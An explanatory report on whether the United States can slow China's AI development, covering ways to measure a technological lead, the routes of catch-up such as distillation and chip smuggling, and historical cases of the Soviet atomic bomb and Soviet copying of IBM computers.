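# Whether a state can slow or contain a rival's AI development, and how quickly followers catch up

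## How a technological lead is measured and what can slow a follower

States that lead in a technology have often tried to keep it from rivals by guarding secrets, withholding goods, wrecking industrial plants or negotiating limits. They did so with the atomic bomb, computers, fighter aircraft and the most advanced computer chips. The United States is now trying to slow China's development of artificial intelligence (AI). American companies build most *frontier models*, which are AI models among the most capable of their time, and Chinese companies are roughly half a year behind.

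In 2026 some leaders of those American companies began to ask whether they should slow their own work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had started to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to keep up. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among those who joined the call for *pacing*. Parrack defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to put AI to use.

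Amodei wrote that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", a passage Qian quotes at the start of *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. If US companies slow by more than that lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects an outright stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, used the same lead to argue against slowing at all. In a remark reprinted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, he put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

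Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

### Four measures of a lead

A lead is hard to measure partly because people state it in months without saying which interval they mean. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the leader's and the follower's best systems at one moment, and in AI it is usually given in points on an index of test results. The *calendar lag* is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. *Catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. Most published figures give the calendar lag, because it can be calculated from the record of past models. A leader considering slowing down needs to know the catch-up time instead, which has to be forecast.

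A hypothetical example shows how far the gap in ability and the lag in time can diverge. On some scale of ability, the leader has gained 2 points a month for years and is now at 100, while the follower is at 88. The gap is 12 points, and the lag is six months because the leader passed 88 six months ago. The leader then stops improving.

Suppose the leader stops advancing when a follower is 12 points, or six months, behind. A follower that gains 2 points a month from its own research catches up in six months, so its catch-up time equals its lag. A second follower gains only half a point a month from its own research, but copying from the leader also closes an eighth of the remaining gap each month. At a gap of 12 points, copying adds 1.5 points a month, so this follower also gains 2 points a month, and an outside observer could not tell it from the first. But copying adds less as the gap shrinks,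 so the second follower needs about eleven months to catch up. A third follower, which has just opened large new data centres and gains 3 points a month unaided, needs four months.

| Months since the leader stopped | Points still missing: own research only | Points still missing: mostly copying | Points still missing: new data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 8.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.7 | 0 |
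| 6 | 0 | 3.6 | |
| 8 | | 1.9 | |
| 11 | | 0 | |

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds an economic model along these lines for two AI powers. Gan takes a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time from a published scenario and calculates that copying must initially supply about 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the same follower had the leader's computing power, the catch-up time would fall to 4.4 months. These numbers illustrate a mechanism, and the share of copying is calculated from the scenario's figures rather than measured.

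Forecasts of when a follower will catch up are hard to interpret. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap, how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, from a forward-looking gap, how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Kimi K3, a Chinese model of July 2026, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier by the backward-looking measure. The paper's trend lines projected that Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 8.6 to 11 months after its release in April, and more than three of those months had already passed in July. The trend lines also extrapolate from a period when American companies kept producing new models that Chinese developers could learn from, so they can't be used to predict what would happen after a halt.

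The *response window* is the time left to act between learning of a rival's advance and the moment that advance becomes decisive. Suppose both states in the example had agreed to stop, but the copier secretly continued. It would draw level after eleven months. If the leader's intelligence service noticed in month seven, four months would remain, and a laboratory that takes one month to restart would have three to spare. The window can also shrink while the capability gap stays the same. In Gan's model, both sides keep installing chips during a pause, so a follower that starts to cheat after a year of compliance needs 8.6 months to catch up instead of twelve. Inspectors who take ten months to notice would report the breach after the follower had overtaken the leader.

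Whether a lead is decisive depends on what its holder can do with it. Armed forces take years to absorb AI, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, which makes a lead of a few months close to meaningless on the battlefield. If the danger lies in AI that builds better AI, as Amodei fears, a few months could matter a great deal. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the next milestone first. The follower's brief lead could still be decisive, depending on what it could do in that time.

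### How a follower gains, and four ways to slow it

A follower advances partly through its own research and partly through *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from those who have it to those who do not. Most of the routes are old. Scientists read what their rivals publish. Governments and firms buy the machines, or the tools to make them. They also hire people who have done the work elsewhere and bring *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that comes with practice and cannot be fully written down. Spies bring drawings and samples. Engineers can take the finished product apart, and even seeing it from a distance proves that it is possible and hints at which approach worked.

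ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese AI companies to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. The more common term is *fast-following*, which covers everything a trailing developer gains from the leader's work. Researchers read blog posts about promising techniques and pick up gossip from parties in San Francisco. Companies buy the same training material as American laboratories a few months later, at a much lower price. They also rent or smuggle chips. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, that rented access abroad supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. Gains from gossip and theft can't be traced in the same way, so any estimate of the total followers gain depends heavily on judgement.

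A leader can reply in four ways, and each of them blocks some routes and leaves others open.

Secrecy limits what a rival learns from publications, espionage and loose talk, but not what it discovers through its own research. Before any nuclear bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd pressed his colleagues to keep quiet about fission. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises a study that found his efforts had limited or ambiguous success. Hatz also relays Zaidi and Dafoe's argument that secrecy harms the side that practises it by stifling deliberation at home and undermining the trust that any later agreement would need.

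*Denial* means withholding goods, knowledge or people that a rival needs. Export controls on chips are the current example. Denial affects the follower's own research where it depends on the withheld goods, but it also gives the follower a reason to make substitutes. According to Mint, Alibaba will increasingly train its models on chips from its own subsidiary.

A state can use sabotage or force directly against a follower's AI work, but it risks retaliation. One strategy Hatz reviews, by Hendrycks and colleagues, would have AI powers deter one another by threatening such attacks.

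Agreement is the only one of the four that requires the follower's consent, and the only one that can stop the follower's own research without violence. It needs terms that both sides can verify and the weaker side can accept. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

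These methods can interfere with each other. Amodei wants Washington to seek coordination with Beijing while keeping its chip controls, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists stronger protection against model theft among his proposals. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese experts who say that American calls to slow down and to race ahead both serve to contain China. A leading state that wants a treaty will have to negotiate it with people who hold that view.

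### What an AI project needs

How well any of this works on AI depends on what goes into a model: chips, electricity, data, researchers and methods.

The chips and the electricity to run them provide *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic before the US Senate's foreign relations committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools that make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic elsewhere describes compute as the most important ingredient of frontier models. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it has an interest in the answer. Qian thinks that Americans exaggerate most Chinese advantages but agrees that the supply of advanced chips and memory is the binding constraint.

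China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, though Qian notes that almost two-thirds of its consumption goes to industry. Spare power can help to run inefficient chips, but it cannot make up for a shortage of chips. China also has less of an advantage in data than its size suggests. Laboratories in both countries begin by training on much the same internet content, which is mostly Western and only about 1.1 percent of which is in Chinese. Gains at the frontier increasingly come from a later stage, *post-training*, which requires specialised exercises and examples, some of which Chinese companies still buy.

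Researchers move between countries less often than stories of famous returnees suggest. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to research that Qian cites. They stay partly for the pay and partly because they want chips to run experiments on, so a country that lacks compute gradually becomes short of researchers too.

Methods are very easy to copy once they are known. A trained model can also be copied. It consists of *model weights*, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who has them can run it. Developers of an *open-weight model* let anyone download the weights, as most of the leading Chinese companies do with their best models. If a model is closed, a follower can steal the weights or use *distillation*, which involves sending the model a great many questions and training another model on the answers. Distillation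 takes money and compute, but far less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

Parrack concludes that an American lead in models is "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing weights, copying methods or distilling, and that American laboratories are not on course to defend themselves against a determined state. But even with a perfect copy of the best model, China would still have to run it on its own chips. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, and estimates that the United States could then run about nine times as many copies. The capability gap can therefore fall to zero while a large difference in power remains, which comparisons of test scores would not show.

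### Why people reach for the bomb

Much of the argument about slowing AI borrows from nuclear history, and Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that do so. The comparison is attractive because AI and nuclear technology both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and might do harm on a global scale. The rivalry between the United States and China resembles the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. Nuclear history also offers institutions to imitate, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency with its inspectors.

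AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways that weaken the comparison. A bomb is one kind of weapon, while AI has uses across the whole economy. States ran the early nuclear programmes, but private companies run the AI ones. Software changes quickly and is easy to hide, and even chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. No event has produced agreement about AI's dangers like the agreement about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is instructive. That seems right, provided that someone examines why the policy would not work.

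Two differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter most for how fast followers catch up. First, model weights have no nuclear counterpart. A state that stole a bomb design still had to build the plants that make the explosive material, whereas stolen weights run as soon as they reach a suitable computer. Second, a nuclear programme reaches a clear goal with its first working bomb, whereas the leader in AI keeps improving its models, so a follower can match last year's best model and still be behind.

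### Five questions for every case

Given such differences, the cases are comparable only if they answer the same questions:

1. How large was the lead at the start?
2. What did the leader do to slow the follower?
3. How long did the leader expect the follower to take?
4. How long did it take?
5. What did the leader do with the time?

The gap between the third answer and the fourth shows how well governments judge a response window during it. The fourth answer alone provides little evidence of whether the slowing worked, because we can't observe how the same programme would have gone without the embargo or the bombing.

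Amodei thinks that calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what the extra time was for, but that today's models give safety researchers something worth studying. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that a leader could leave safety work until the end. Ord, whose history of the Manhattan Project Hatz discusses, argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind, leaving very little time for that work.

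## The Soviet atomic bomb, 1945–1949

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years and six weeks. It began on 16 July 1945, when the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that the United States ran with British and Canadian help, tested a bomb in New Mexico. It ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one in Kazakhstan. American officials had been forecasting the first Soviet test since 1945, and nearly all of them expected it later than it happened.

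The Soviet Union began far behind the United States. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Nuclear Museum, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, estimates that the project had about a thousand people in early 1945, perhaps fewer. In May its leaders asked for 400 more staff at the main laboratory. They had no plants to produce bomb material. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the European part of Russia. The first Soviet reactor started at the end of 1946, four years after the first American one.

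### Secrecy, uranium and the Baruch Plan

In May 1945 a committee met to advise Truman on the bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, most of those present wanted to protect the American monopoly for the time being but conceded that the United States could not keep the secrets for long.

In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted almost all information about making nuclear weapons and their materials and ended most exchanges with Britain. By then the most damaging leaks had happened, many of them through Britain. According to Voices of the Manhattan Project, for a couple of years during the war Moscow learned about the American work mainly from sources in the British programme. The American government had also published an official history, the Smyth Report, within days of the bombing of Nagasaki. It described in general terms how the Americans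 had produced their bomb material but left out the design of the bomb.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also tried to buy up uranium ore through the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body he chaired. Most of the ore it bought came from the Belgian Congo. In a secret memorandum of December 1945, Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97 percent of the output of the countries then producing uranium. Later accounts often overstate this as 97 percent of all known uranium. Groves put the Trust's share at only 35 percent for large low-grade deposits that a state might develop over ten years or more without regard to cost, and he divided the rest between Russia and Argentina. He thought Russia could probably not use its ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", which Stalin was prepared to do.

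Groves used force as well as money. Near the end of the war, he had bombers hit a plant north of Berlin that had made uranium metal for the German bomb project. American troops took 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area that was due to pass to Soviet control. Soviet intelligence knew that the Americans were trying to keep uranium out of Soviet hands. Washington later restricted exports of equipment that might help produce uranium.

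The United States also tried to reach an agreement. Under the Baruch Plan of June 1946, an international authority would have taken over dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and the Americans would have given up their bombs once its controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. The physicist Niels Bohr and Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, had hoped to avoid an arms race by telling other countries how the bomb was developed, but not the details of its manufacture. In a passage from his book quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Holloway argues that Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had been more open, because he saw their monopoly as the danger.

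### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects the forecasts that circulated in Washington and the press of how long the Soviets would take to build a bomb, which ranged from two years to never. The table lists the main ones alongside American and British intelligence estimates.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb | Main reasons |
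|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves | About ten years at a peacetime pace, sooner with a major effort | Science would take three years, industry longer |
| October 1945 | Groves | 5 to 20 years | Depended on effort and on how much secrecy the Soviets gave up |
| October 1945 | Leó Szilárd | Perhaps six years | Able Soviet physicists |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years, more likely 20 | Weak industry and engineers, work in complete secrecy |
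| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | Five years, so about 1951 | Incentives, talent, technology and access to uranium |
| October 1946 | American intelligence | Between 1950 and 1953 | Soviet capabilities, projected from American experience |
| December 1947 | CIA | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 | Shortage of good ore and equipment |
| July 1948 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | The same, with a higher figure for ore reserves |
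| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 | Shortage of uranium |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | Unknown scale of work on low-grade ore |

The Soviet test came five days after the last of these.

Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes the advice Groves took in May and June 1945 from the companies that built his plants. An official of DuPont, a chemical company that had once built an ammonia plant in Moscow, recalled mechanics who let machinery "pound itself to death". James Rafferty of Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to copy the plant that separated uranium by gaseous diffusion. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, estimated that they would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the one at Hanford in Washington State, assuming they already had the basic plans.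 In 1948 Groves told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb within ten years of Japan's surrender, even with a complete set of American blueprints.

Many of the physicists had met their Soviet colleagues between the wars and thought them as capable as the scientists at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. But Arthur Compton, who had directed the wartime laboratory in Chicago, said in 1948 that the Soviets would need at least four more years and that he would not be surprised if they still had no bomb in 1970. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, wrote that year that they would not have one for a long time. Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves, for example, knew how much of the world's uranium output he controlled, which most outsiders did not know.

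The CIA's forecast of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became less accurate as its analysts studied the question. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that they began in 1946 with a simple range of 1950 to 1953, then gave more and more weight to the later years.

### What set the Soviet pace

Stalin's government had known about the bomb for years but had done little about it. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, and a spy's copy of its report reached Moscow that October. German armies were advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. According to The Independent, he once warned an adviser that the whole intelligence staff would end up in the cellar if the reports proved false. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, read the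 British report that autumn and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought. Even in the summer of 1945, when the spy Klaus Fuchs reported that the Americans were about to test a bomb, the Soviet leaders saw no need to hurry.

After Hiroshima, Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. Internal documents called the bomb "Problem Number One".

Fuchs was a German-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944. He gave Moscow a sketch of the American plutonium bomb showing its components and main dimensions. Others inside the Manhattan Project also passed on secrets, including Oscar Seborer, whose role stayed hidden for seventy years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

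Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any of this material. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test, cites Holloway's book for the estimate that the material saved a year or two. The estimate depends on how good Soviet physics already was. By 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had made much progress in working out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction. The scientists needed that ability to use the stolen secrets at all, because Kurchatov could not tell most of them where his ideas came from. He suggested promising lines of research in seminars and left his colleagues to do the work.

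Stolen design secrets alone probably saved less time than Holloway's estimate suggests, because a finished design would have had to wait for plutonium. The first large Soviet reactor for making plutonium began work in mid-1948, and the project had enough for a bomb only shortly before the test. Spying could bring the test forward only by speeding up the reactors and plants or by preventing a failed design. It seems to have helped with both. The spies also reported on plutonium production, and Beria could insist on a copy of the American bomb, which he knew would work, although his designers had a more advanced version on paper.

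It is harder to tell how much the Smyth Report helped, because Kurchatov already had fuller accounts from the spies. But he could give a published book to any engineer, which he could not do with secret papers. Steury counts published information and the certainty that a bomb would work among the Soviet advantages that American analysts failed to allow for.

Uranium ore was a more pressing problem than bomb design. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its uranium, because it had hardly looked for any. Khariton had gone to Germany that May with a group of scientists, and he and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Khariton recalled Kurchatov estimating that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. If so, one lucky find saved about as much time as the lower estimate for all the spying, although a year saved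 on the reactor may not have meant a year saved on the bomb. In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in their zone of Germany, and most of the uranium for the early project came from Eastern Europe.

Official figures suggest that finding and mining uranium ore took about half of the project's labour. The figures, which Holloway gave the Nuclear Museum, are for 1951, two years after the test. Of more than 600,000 people in the project, some 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe and over 100,000 were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union. Another 200,000 or more worked in construction, and only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that produced bomb material.

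The German specialists helped mostly with materials too. The Soviet Union took about 200 of them, but most of Germany's leading nuclear scientists had moved west to avoid capture. Nikolaus Riehl, probably the most useful of the specialists, helped set up the plant that made uranium metal for the reactors. After the bomb worked, he became the only German to receive the highest Soviet honour.

Prisoners from the labour camps did much of the manual work. Gordin argues that Stalin could also strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe and starve the civilian economy without facing unrest, which few governments could have done after such a war. Absolute priority probably mattered more than anything else on this list, because Soviet leaders had received spies' reports since 1941 but gained little from them until Stalin gave the project that priority. Even then, the Soviets took 32 months to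 get from their first reactor to their first bomb, compared with 31 for the Americans.

American purchases of uranium ore slowed the Soviet project. Gordin thinks they hampered it significantly, and the Soviet panic over supplies in 1945 supports his view, but nobody can say how many months of delay they caused.

### Why the long forecast failed

Groves was right about many of the obstacles. According to Gordin, the shortage of uranium, the ruined factories and the needs of civilians delayed the Soviet bomb most, and the physics was the easier part. But Groves misjudged what a government would do about these obstacles. He estimated what the Soviet economy could manage under normal conditions.

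Houghton attributes the mistake to mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets would do things the American way. That explains part of it, since the Manhattan Project had built several kinds of plant at once, and the gas-diffusion plant, for which Rafferty allowed ten years, was one of the hardest. But the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so the relevant forecast was Carpenter's four or five years for a plant like Hanford. Counted from June 1945, his estimate meant 1949 or 1950. Even that was too long, since the Soviet plutonium reactor was running about three years after he gave it.

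The CIA's mistake was mainly about uranium ore. Its analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed little good uranium in the Soviet Union. The surveys were right about quality, since Soviet ore often contained only one or two percent uranium, while the best ore under American control contained 50 percent or more. But by 1946 the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Ural Mountains, and the analysts had no direct evidence of them.

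They did have a strong hint from a factory at Bitterfeld in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer there reported that it had begun making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. According to reports the next month, it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. That much calcium of such purity had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and shipping papers later showed it was going to Riehl's plant. Analysts calculated from these deliveries that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The known uranium reserves could not support nearly that much, so the analysts trusted the reserve figures and concluded that the programme was going badly.

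The same report, of June 1947, contains a much better forecast. The analysts worked out a worst case in which the Soviets already had a small experimental reactor and then advanced as fast as the Americans had. The Americans had taken 31 months from that point, so the analysts gave January 1950 as the absolute lower limit. The real date was about five months earlier because the Soviet reactor had started at the end of 1946. An analyst who had treated the worst case as the most likely one would have been nearly right, but the CIA kept moving its best guess towards 1953.

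In July 1948 the CIA told Truman in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that earlier figures for Soviet uranium had been too low. It raised the number of bombs it expected the Soviet Union to have by 1955 but kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first one. Until at least 1950, it also continued to believe that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. Steury adds that the office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb.

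Gordin also notes that some forecasters may have taken "having the bomb" to mean a working reactor, and others a test, a stockpile or the means to hit American cities. A forecast of "five years" could refer to any of these, and people who gave it in 1945 were still giving it in 1949. The CIA's forecast missed the first test by almost four years but was closer for a stockpile. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

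### Detection and the American response

The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union and detected the test using aircraft. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, had made the air force responsible for detecting foreign nuclear explosions. Northrup and Rock, writing in the CIA's journal, describe two years of arguments over money, in which the first budget request fell from $30 million to $6 million. A provisional network of flights was running routinely by the spring of 1949, although the forecasts gave little reason to hurry.

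On 3 September, five days after the test, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. The detection system's 111 earlier alarms had all had natural causes. This time the air force sent up more planes, and British crews and a naval station collecting rainwater in Alaska also found traces. On 9 September the CIA's director told Truman of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific, as quoted in Foreign Policy. Laboratories worked out that a plutonium bomb had exploded in the last days of August, and a panel of scientists including Oppenheimer agreed.

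The rest of the government had not yet taken the evidence into account. On 16 September, while the samples were still being analyzed, a Defense Department research board ordered a halt to further spending on the detection system, but it soon withdrew the order. On 20 September the CIA's analysts again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test three days later, 25 days after it had happened. The CIA's director told Congress that his agency had been wrong by only a few months, but that was true only of the earliest date it had considered possible.

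Truman's announcement surprised Moscow, which had hoped to hide the test to avoid spurring the Americans on. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, and in April officials completed NSC 68, a report that called for massive military spending. Burr also thinks that having the bomb made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of South Korea that June.

Washington had made much less use of the four years before the test. Its stockpile grew slowly, from nine bombs in 1946 to 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, and Fuchs kept Moscow informed of how few there were. Some officials hoped the bomb would serve as a "master card" in negotiations over Eastern Europe, but according to Holloway they never worked out a clear strategy for this. Stalin took a harder line to show that the bomb did not frighten him. American leaders had also planned for the monopoly to last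 longer than it did.

The gap was shorter for the hydrogen bomb. The United States exploded its first thermonuclear device, which was far too large for any aircraft to carry, on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb a little over nine months later, on 12 August 1953, but its simpler design could not reach the same power. According to the National Security Archive (2018), American analysts concluded that the Soviet Union first tested a two-stage device, like the American one, near Semipalatinsk in late 1955. By that measure, the Soviet Union was three years behind.

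Both counts are shorter than the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs. Soviet physicists developed the hydrogen bomb independently, in Holloway's judgement, and had begun thinking about it before 1949. They also already had the mines, reactors and laboratories that had taken most of those four years to build. Countries that had to build these from a smaller industrial base, as Pakistan later did, needed much longer.

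## Copying complex machines: Soviet computers and Chinese fighter jets

The Soviet Union matched the first American atomic bomb in four years, but it never caught up in computers. China has had similar trouble with fighter jet engines. Both had large budgets, stolen documents and foreign machines to take apart. But a computer or a jet contains far more parts than a bomb, customers need thousands of computers rather than a few, and the leaders brought out better models every few years.

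### CoCom and what it restricted

The United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris in 1950 and dissolved in 1994. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members eventually included Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They agreed unanimously on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses, and each government enforced the lists through its own export licences. A government that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others for an exception.

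The industrial list covered powerful computers and much of the machinery for making them, but smaller computers often got through. By 1973 the Soviet Union had imported about 200 Western computers, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), and Western governments had let IBM sell some of its current models to Eastern Europe. They were stricter about the largest machines. The Soviet Union spent three years trying to buy a Cyber 76, a $13 million American computer, saying it was for a United Nations weather-forecasting system. The US government blocked the sale in 1977 because, according to *Time*, officials considered advanced computers essential to developing modern weapons.

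The US government also tried to keep the Soviets from buying whole factories. In the early 1970s it refused to let an American firm export two plants, together worth nearly $50 million, for making magnetic tape and disks.

### The decision to copy IBM

In April 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. The Soviet Union had no equivalent. Programs written for one Soviet model rarely ran on another, and sometimes failed even on a second machine of the same model. Most Soviet computers were also better suited to engineering calculations than to processing the office records that economic planners needed.

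Accounts differ on when the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, reported that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision around 1964. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, a Moscow computer institute reported favourably on the series in 1966. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* dates the first announcement to 1967. The official Soviet history dates the decision to December 1969, when the Soviet Union and five East European allies signed an agreement to build the machines together. If Holland's date is right, Moscow chose the design within months of IBM's announcement, and the first customers received the copies about eight years later.

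The Soviets called the copies the Unified System, or Ryad, which means "series". The CIA thought the idea was sound because a proven design would save years of development and give Soviet users access to IBM's large library of programs. Some Soviet computer scientists opposed the decision, and a few found it degrading.

Soviet agents may also have obtained embargoed System/360 computers and their documentation. The CIA thought these would have helped engineers build a prototype sooner but would not have eased the move from the laboratory to mass production, which turned out to be the hard part. In 1967 the Soviets planned to start series production in 1970, but their factories were not yet mass-producing integrated circuits, the chips on which the IBM design depended. By mid-1973 the programme was at least three years late, and Soviet factories had built only a few dozen machines. Soviet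 officials seem to have hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 a year by 1975, while the CIA expected a few hundred.

The programme was expensive as well as slow. Soviet sources said it employed 300,000 people in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, while the whole American computer industry employed about 172,000. A Soviet academician put its cost at 10 billion rubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate, compared with the roughly $5 billion IBM spent on the original.

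### How far behind, and whether the lag grew

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates on which American and Soviet customers first received equivalent civilian products. The table gives its estimates, which are based on information up to November 1984.

| Equipment | American lead in years |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 |
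| Mainframes (Ryad) | 7–8 |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 |
| Magnetic disks | About 10 |

Soviet mainframes stayed about the same number of years behind IBM's from one generation to the next. The first Ryad machines reached customers seven to eight years after the System/360, and the second family followed IBM's next series, the System/370, by the same interval. The lag may have shrunk in minicomputers, since one Soviet model of the early 1980s came perhaps three years after the American machine it seemed to copy.

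Dates of first delivery understate the Soviet lag, because a first delivery could be a single unreliable machine. The CIA added about four years to the lag in mainframes to account for quantity, quality and price, bringing it to 11 or 12 years. Soviet officials hoped to make 1,000 minicomputers a year by 1982. By the end of 1981, customers worldwide had installed almost 100,000 of the American machines that the main Soviet models copied.

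The CIA expected the American lead to grow slightly during the rest of the 1980s. Even a steady seven-year lag meant a larger gap in computing power with each generation, because computers were improving so quickly. Soviet engineers made progress, but they never outpaced the Americans for long enough to catch up.

### What held the Soviet Union back

Poor components caused the most immediate trouble. To make 3,000 of the simplest Ryads a year, the Soviets would have needed 50 to 60 million integrated circuits. In 1972 they made an estimated 30 to 40 million of all kinds, and makers of military equipment also wanted the best ones. Disk drives, which every Ryad needed, were scarce. Circuits in the largest model of the first family overheated, so the Soviets moved that model to the second family.

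Low output also kept quality low. American chip makers said they owed much of their quality to volume, because engineers at a factory that makes millions of chips soon learn which steps in the process spoil them. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller, which gave Soviet engineers far fewer failures to learn from.

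Central planning made all of this worse. Factories often met their production quotas by neglecting quality, and managers gained little by taking a risk on a new product. One institute would design a machine that another ministry's factory could not make, and secrecy kept engineers from learning that colleagues elsewhere had already solved a problem. Customers also had reason to resist the new computers, since the smallest Ryad that the Soviets made themselves cost nearly twice as much as the Minsk-32, an older Soviet model with about the same computing power. The country's largest computer factory therefore kept making the Minsk-32 and planned to triple its output by 1975.

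The Soviet system had produced the atomic bomb by giving it absolute priority, but computers had to work in thousands of ordinary offices and factories, which needed spare parts, repairs and trained programmers. The CIA thought that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important projects in 1985 but that other users would face shortages.

Copying probably contributed to the lag in mainframes, since Soviet engineers could not copy a machine before IBM had made it. When the first Ryads reached customers, IBM was already selling the System/370. Adapting IBM's programs was also harder than the Soviets had expected. And they had designed good machines of their own. The BESM-6, a scientific computer of the 1960s, added two numbers in 1.1 microseconds, while the newer ES-1030, a mid-sized Ryad, took 6.5.

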